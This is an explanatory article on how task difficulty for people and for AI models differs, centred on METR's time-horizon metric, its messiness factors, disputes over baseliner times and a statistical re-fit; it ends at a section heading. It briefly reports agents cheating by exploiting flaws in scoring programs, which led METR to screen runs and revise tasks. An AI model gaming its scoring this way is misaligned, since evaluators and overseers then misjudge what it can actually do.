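# Choosing test tasks when people and AI models find different tasks hard

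## Two ways to rank tasks by difficulty

Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the model succeeded. Many recent benchmarks test agents on work such as repairing software. An agent is a model together with the tools and program loop through which it acts. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, that score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard they were. Evaluators usually describe difficulty by how long the tasks take people, for example by saying that most take a programmer an hour and a few take a day.

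People and models find different tasks hard. An agent may finish a job that would take an engineer a day but miscount the mugs in a photograph. When the two difficulty rankings differ, a statement such as "the model can do tasks that take people two hours" depends on which two-hour tasks the evaluators picked. Forecasts of automation and some safety thresholds rely on such statements, so the choice of tasks can change a forecast or whether a model meets a threshold.

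### Human difficulty

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people. Its most direct measure is human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Evaluators either estimate this time or measure it by paying people, known as baseliners, to attempt the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built its best-known metric on human time.

Measuring difficulty takes less work in software projects, because engineers can estimate the size of a ticket (a request for a bug fix or a new feature) before anyone starts on it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tickets that OpenAI released with the creators of the original SWE-bench, includes professional developers' estimates of how long each fix would take. They put 196 of the fixes (39%) at under 15 minutes, 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three at more than four hours. Epoch AI, a research group that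 tracks AI progress, points out that these estimates assume an experienced engineer who already knows the code.

Price can stand in for difficulty wherever people buy and sell the work, on the assumption that a $1,000 job takes more hours than a $100 job. Experts can also rate difficulty without timing data or prices. For example, reviewers for Terminal Bench 3, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, consider a task too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days (quoted in Bercovich, 2026, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*).

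Evaluators like these measures because anyone can understand them and they are available before any model has run. Human time also puts very different tasks on one scale, which Toby Ord calls a "common currency" in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Unlike a measure based on model results, human time stays the same when a new model comes out.

Different measures of difficulty can rank the same tasks differently. In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Filan (2026) asked why METR had chosen time over a rating from 1 to 10, the years of education a task requires, or the share of people who succeed at it. Filan noted that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes about as long as solving a simple differential equation, for people who can do each, yet most people would call the equation harder. David Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR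 wanted to leave expertise out of its measure because many tests already covered it, and models that could solve olympiad mathematics still struggled with errands like booking a flight. Rein hoped that time would more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires, but conceded that METR had not tried every alternative.

### Model difficulty

Model difficulty is how hard a task is for AI models. The straightforward measure is the failure rate, which is 30% if models fail the task in 30 of 100 attempts. But a task's failure rate also depends on which models attempted it, so a task that only strong models attempted will look easier than an identical task that weak models attempted too.

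Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every item together, from the record of who solved what. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a model has ability 2. On a task of difficulty 1, the gap is 1, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The chance is 50% on a task of difficulty 2 and 12% on a task of difficulty 4. Only the gap matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) set the average ability to zero. They fitted the formula to 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. Many combinations of agent and task were missing, and a table of raw failure rates handles missing combinations badly.

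A fitted difficulty reflects whatever made agents fail. As Krsteski and Meyer note, that can include an impossible task or an overly strict marking rule, and a task will look easy if the models were exposed to it before. The Rasch model also gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, so it assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that getting ten results for each of 100 tasks takes 1,000 full runs and about 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A designer would rather know which tasks are worth including before doing all those runs.

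### The success curve and its slope

A success curve connects the two kinds of difficulty. It gives a model's predicted chance of success as a function of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log time horizon − log human time)))

This is the Rasch formula with two changes. The logarithm of human time replaces the difficulty that item response theory would estimate from model results, and each model gets its own slope. The time horizon is the human time at which the bracket is zero, so the curve predicts a 50% chance that the model will succeed.

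The slope describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. These examples use base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of human time counts as one step. With a slope of 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has a 27% chance of success and a task four times as long has a 12% chance. With a slope of 0.2, the chances are 45% and 40%. When the slope is flat, human time predicts little about success, but the formula still returns a time horizon in hours and minutes.

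### Six invented tasks

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. The usual version, Spearman's rho, is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose one model attempts each of six tasks many times, with these invented results (rank 1 is the easiest task).

| Human time | Model's success rate | Rank for people | Rank for the model | Squared difference |
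|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 90% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 240 minutes | 80% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 480 minutes | 10% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For n tasks without ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49. *HUME* (2025), which compared people and models on text tasks, reported a similar correlation of 0.52 between human and language-model scores across 19 task-language pairs.

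A success curve fitted to the six tasks gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. The curve is shallow, falling only from 80% at two minutes to 40% at eight hours, and its predictions for individual tasks can be far off. It predicts 70% success on the ten-minute task, where the model succeeds 30% of the time, and 46% on the four-hour task, where the model succeeds 80% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator can run only three tasks. With the tasks of 2, 60 and 480 minutes, success falls from 90% to 50% to 10%, rho is 1, and human time appears to predict the model's success very well. With the tasks of 10, 60 and 240 minutes, success rises from 30% to 50% to 80%, rho is −1, and the model seems to do better on longer tasks. The average scores are close, at 50% and 53%. Other choices change the average as well. The tasks of 2, 30 and 240 minutes average 88%, and the remaining three average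 30%, although each set contains a short, a medium and a long task.

A pocket calculator is the extreme case. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, plus more carrying and adding. People get slower and make more mistakes as the numbers grow. A calculator with a ten-digit display gets all of these products right, so its success curve is flat and its limit can't be expressed as an amount of human time. Its limit is the length of the answer. The product 98,765 × 87,654 fits on the display, but a million times a million overflows it, even though a child can work that out by counting zeros.

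Language models sometimes do better on tasks considered harder for people. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on the small chores that behavioural economists use to make volunteers exert effort. The models averaged 100% on addition, which these economists consider mentally demanding, and 27% on counting zeros, which they consider less demanding.

### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

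Researchers have observed for decades that machines struggle with things people find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. Researchers first met this surprise in the early 1970s, he recounted in *The Universal Robot*, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers. Programs that only had to reason performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot-control programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec estimated that computers of the day were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. He attributed the gap to evolution, because animals have practised seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while humans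 have practised abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand.

People have often used Moravec's paradox to predict what AI will master next. Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the two difficulties are bound to look negatively correlated. In the example of six invented tasks, removing the two-minute task, which is easy for both, and the eight-hour task, which is hard for both, changes rho from 0.49 to −0.4. Narayanan's objection leaves open what the correlation would be over a fair sample of tasks, but it removes the grounds for assuming that it is negative.

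*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, gave the idea its current name. It describes the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on either side of it. The researchers studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked through 18 tasks related to developing a new product. Those with access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. The other consultants analysed a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of those without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. Answers written with AI were nonetheless rated more coherent.

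The experiment is good evidence that experienced professionals can misjudge where a model will fail. It doesn't show how often task difficulty differs between people and models, because it measured people working with a model rather than the model alone, and its only task outside the frontier was chosen for being outside it.

### Three questions that are often run together

Claims based on how hard people find tasks usually assume answers to three questions, which can have different answers: whether the human and AI difficulty rankings agree, whether they agree equally well in every domain, and whether the tested tasks resemble the work the claim is about.

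Published measures of agreement between the two rankings range from clearly positive to clearly negative. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked people and 18 models elementary questions and found a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and models were weak at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. But the question writers had kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models got wrong, so the sample left out much of what is easy for both, as Narayanan describes. The five best models also answered 96% to 98% of the final questions correctly, so "hard" is relative here. Agreement also depends on the kind of model. On deliberately scrambled computer code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found correlations between 0.30 and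 0.47 for small models trained to reason step by step, and near zero for models tuned for coding or for following instructions. Agreement may also weaken over time, since the analysis in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that human labels describe model difficulty less well as models reason better.

Human time may predict model success well in one domain and badly in another. Alternatively, longer tasks may be harder for models in both domains, but models may reach their limit at tasks that take people hours in one and minutes in the other. METR (2026) reports the second kind of difference, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that agents solved a larger share of contest challenges than human teams in every category except reverse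 engineering (working out what a finished program does). A correlation computed across several domains depends partly on the share of tasks from each.

Even if the two rankings agreed perfectly within a test, its tasks might not resemble the work in question. METR explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. They also favour automatically scored tasks, which a program can mark right or wrong, and AI companies train their models heavily on tasks of this type. Most jobs involve much more, such as prior knowledge of a project or instructions that leave the goal vague. In the interview with Filan, Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they come with scoring rules and tell the agent what to do, whereas much of the difficulty of real work is figuring out what to do.

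## METR's time horizon: ranking software tasks by how long people take

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to track AI progress over a longer period than ordinary benchmarks can cover. A new benchmark is usually too hard for every model at first and too easy for the best ones within a few years. Ranking tasks by how long people take let Kwa and colleagues put models from 2019, which barely managed single steps, on the same scale as agents that complete hours of work.

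### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original collection had 170 tasks from three suites, and Kwa and colleagues scored all of them automatically. The 66 shortest come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which METR wrote to measure early models. Each is a single step that takes a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench and are machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours.

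METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. The people attempting HCAST tasks worked towards a target score and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app built for them, because the usual setup adds at least several seconds to each timing, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. In total, METR collected more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours.

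METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average gives two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very slow attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted model performance better.

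Failed attempts don't count towards human time. About half of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, often for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early because they could expect to earn more on another task. But leaving out failures also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because when most people fail a task, its human time is based only on those who finished. This bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

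RE-Bench baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. Each of these tasks therefore counts as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. When METR had no successful timed attempt at a task, as with 21 of the original HCAST tasks, a researcher estimated its length.

### From attempts to a time horizon

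Each agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results, gives the current number as six. METR checks the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and marks each as a success or failure. It also gives similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four crossword tasks counts as two.

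METR then fits a success curve to each model's results. Suppose that the fit for an invented model is

log-odds of success = 4.2 − 0.6 × log₂(human time in minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 50% the two chances are equal, so the log-odds are zero. They reach zero when log₂(human time) is 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Then log₂(human time) is (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 4.7, so the 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

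The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If the coefficients were 2.1 and 0.3, the 50% horizon would still be 128 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be only five minutes. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons aren't fully independent measurements, because METR calculates both from the same two-coefficient curve. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve.

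Failures on easy tasks can distort the 50% horizon too. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them let the curve be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

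### How well human time predicted success

Human time predicted success well over the whole range of tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. R² was about 0.8, so human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in success rate between tasks. The figure is so high partly because averaging over models removes much of what is peculiar to each one. The wide range of tasks also raises it, since almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank choosing a file name below an eight-hour programming project. Predictions within a narrower range can be much worse. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two.

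Human time also misses something that makes tasks hard for many models. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate that human time predicted. If human time captured everything that models share, these differences would be uncorrelated between models. Their average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates, so models tended to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when each test of it was costly.

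Tasks that take people about the same time can differ widely in difficulty for a model. When METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about which tasks GPT-5 could do, and a different selection of two-hour tasks could have given it a success rate near 0% or near 100%.

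A small change to a task can make it harder for people and easier for a model. In one HCAST task, the solver has to find a fact in "the AR report", somewhere in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues made a second version with meaningless file and folder names, and told solvers only that the answer was in one of the files. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the first version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and then guessed. In the second version, it didn't have those words to search for, so it looked more widely.

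### Messier tasks

Real work often involves vague goals, unclear feedback or other people, and agents seemed to struggle with such tasks. To test this, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, giving one point for each factor present.

| Factor | When a task gets the point |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from or represents a real problem that nobody has simplified |
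| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the work |
| Dynamic environment | Conditions change even if the agent does nothing |
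| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all of the scoring |
| Implicit requirements | The result must be useful for its implied purpose as well as meeting the stated conditions |
| Unclear scoring | The instructions leave out scoring details that affect the best approach |
| Exploitable mistakes | An opponent takes advantage of weak play |
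| No means of checking | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others or run several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not know beforehand |
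| Novel situation | An unusual constraint is a large part of the difficulty |

The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what human time predicted. The researchers caution that they chose the factors partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the effect may differ for much older or newer models.

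Models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. This supports using the horizon to track progress, but it is weaker evidence about work as messy as writing a research paper, because the suite contained no tasks that messy.

### Doubling times and changes to the tasks

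In the original paper, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks moves all the horizons in the same direction.

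Forecasts also depend more on the doubling time than on the measured horizon. The researchers predicted that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In their example, halving the measured horizon would delay that date by about seven months, while halving the speed of progress would delay it by almost five years.

METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, released in January. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, for example because a description was confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The table compares some of the old and new 50% horizons, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

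| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The horizons of the older models fell and those of the newer models rose, which made recent progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it remained 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old results for the earliest models. Since the models were the same, METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably have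 a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR soon began to run out of tasks that were hard for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but doesn't take the specific number literally. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on the public RE-Bench tasks.

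Human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseline times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels suggest, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR considers the correction very uncertain. It regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistical analysis, and calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

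On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the upper end of the curve.

In METR's next major update, on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks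 that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps growing this fast, it will reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027, at least a year before the range Kwa and colleagues predicted. But the 40-hour horizon depends on new tasks whose human times are estimates. If an estimate is off by a factor of four, a task labelled 40 hours could take ten hours or 160. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would not.

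### Disputes over the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists several ways the tasks differ from real work, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other agents. In the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main finding.

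Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Witkin reports that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, but couldn't establish exactly how many of those METR used for the time horizon. But METR later found that removing the tasks it had made public changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, with Opus 4.6 the main exception.

Witkin's most serious objection concerns the baseliners. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so most could earn more by working slowly. Kwa and colleagues at METR say the pay scheme instead encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. Both could be true, since some baseliners may have abandoned tasks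 early while others took their time. In either case, the recorded times would not be those of a typical engineer at work.

The baseliners were also unfamiliar with the projects they worked on. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to contractors and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, a maintainer took about five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while a contractor took 93 minutes. The agents failed in all 30 runs. Contractor times predicted the agents' results on these issues better than maintainer times did. The comparison is rough because it covers only a handful of issues, but it suggests that METR's horizons reflect how long tasks take a newcomer. An employer estimating how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over would need a much shorter figure.

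METR's defenders often reply that errors in human times would change the scale but not the rate of growth. Witkin objects that the errors may vary with task length. A specialist can't be much faster than a baseliner at a two-second task but might finish an eight-hour task in one hour. If so, METR has overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, which makes progress look faster than it is.

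The size of this effect depends on the period. METR's estimates rose by almost 12 doublings from GPT-2 (two seconds) to o3 (110 minutes). If METR overstated the lengths of the long tasks eightfold but got the short ones right, the true increase would be almost nine doublings, and the doubling time would be about nine months instead of seven. This fits Kwa's argument in the note for METR that even errors linked to task length would have little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Such errors would affect estimates of recent growth more. The Time Horizon 1.1 figures rose by about six and a half doublings from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and the same eightfold error would remove three of them. Kwa acknowledges a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error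 in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Weak baselines can also make models look worse compared with people. METR paid its baseliners to spend up to eight hours on a task, but their time horizon would be only about an hour and a half if METR calculated it as it does for models. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative measure, the task length at which the success curves of people and the model intersect. By this measure, Claude has roughly caught up with METR's baseliners. But if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same measure would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes.

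A reader commented on Witkin's article in Transformer that the graph must contain some information. Witkin answered that it supports only the conclusion that AI is improving at software engineering, which nobody doubts. This goes too far. Small samples and odd incentives could easily make a horizon several times too long or too short, but they are unlikely to explain growth by a factor of thousands since 2019. The evidence is much weaker that two new models differ by 20%, or that growth sped up in a single year.

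Kwa takes a similar position in the note for METR, standing by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection of a one-month horizon around 2030, but saying that people overstate the precision of individual horizons. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Different conventions for handling human times could also change the horizons by more than 25%. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average task time by about 25%. Treating a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours would also raise task times, while hiring top engineers would lower them.

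### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could work on them separately. METR has in mind longer tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

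The horizon applies to the kinds of tasks in the suite, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve working with other people and have goals that a program can't score.

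Someone who hands over a task also needs to know how often the agent will fail. In the note for METR, Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at such high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

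Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To work out how much an agent speeds up research, Kwa would measure the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the remaining work themselves.

Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret, because people usually do projects of that length together. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, since none of METR's tasks at the time involved ongoing interaction with a person.

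## The same data with difficulty estimated from AI results

METR fits its success curves by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for models, mainly from which models solved it. This let them see how that difficulty changes with human time, from about a second to 30 hours.

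METR had considered similar changes. In January, it wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand. In its March note on modelling choices, it listed reasonable changes that were too large for that analysis, including separating a task's difficulty for models from the time it takes people.

### Letting the curve bend

Nguyen and Fithian compared their results with a simplified version of METR's formula:

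log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

Each AI model gets its own ability estimate, and all of them share one slope. METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each model, but when METR tested alternatives, a shared slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. This suggests that the separate slopes mostly add noise.

The first of the two new fits, the spline fit, passes human time through a function f:

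log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂(human time))

A spline is a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end. This one can be steep in places and flat in others, but it can never fall, so the fit never predicts that longer tasks are easier. All 26 models share the same f. METR had also tried splines, but their predictions were no better, probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model.

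The other fit, the task-difficulty fit, gives every task a difficulty of its own:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + family effect + task effect

The upper line is the Rasch formula from item response theory with a common slope. In the lower line, human time sets the expected difficulty, the family effect shifts all the tasks in a family together, and the task effect accounts for anything specific to one task. Both effects average zero, but they can give two one-hour tasks very different difficulties.

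The task-difficulty fit also gives less weight to extra runs by one model on one task, because those runs tend to end the same way. In 83% of these sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The simplified METR formula would predict about 60% if runs were independent. An eighth run therefore adds little information to the first seven.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both fits by cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, then fitted the formulas to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. Because each family stayed in one group, results on one crossword task weren't used to predict results on another.

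They scored the predictions in four ways. The Brier score averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, and the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly. A failure on a task shorter than the horizon counts as much as a success on a longer one for the 50% horizon, and four times as much for the 80% horizon. Both new fits beat the simplified METR formula in all 12 combinations of the four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks.

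Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The re-fit therefore changes the estimated history of AI progress more than the estimated horizons of the best models in the data.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Model difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Tasks in this range still differ in difficulty, but human time is a poor predictor of which ones models will fail.

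To illustrate the effect on a time horizon with invented numbers, suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 inside the flat stretch and by 0.6 above it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes takes 3.3 doublings, which lowers the log-odds by 0.33. A model with a three-minute horizon therefore already succeeds on 42% of 30-minute tasks, and its horizon grows tenfold once it reaches 50%. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it lowers the log-odds by 2. A model with a 30-minute horizon therefore succeeds on only 12% of five-hour tasks and must improve much more to reach 50%.

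Nguyen and Fithian find that models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differ much less in their success rates, at every task length, than models separated by a similar multiple elsewhere. The two improvements would look equally large on METR's plot. For some models in this range, the re-fitted horizon falls outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. Estimates of growth since early 2023 start with GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes is in the range where a small change in ability moves the horizon most.

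Because of the flat stretch, it matters how much the shortest tasks contribute to the overall correlation. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, recalculated it without the SWAA tasks, which take at most 30 seconds. R² fell from 0.83 to about 0.5, and the rank correlation between human time and success weakened from −0.90 to −0.71, which is still strong for the narrower range of tasks.

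The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours either. Nguyen and Fithian warn that model difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply on longer tasks, and that checks based on a straight line would not detect this.

### Why the abilities still match METR's plot

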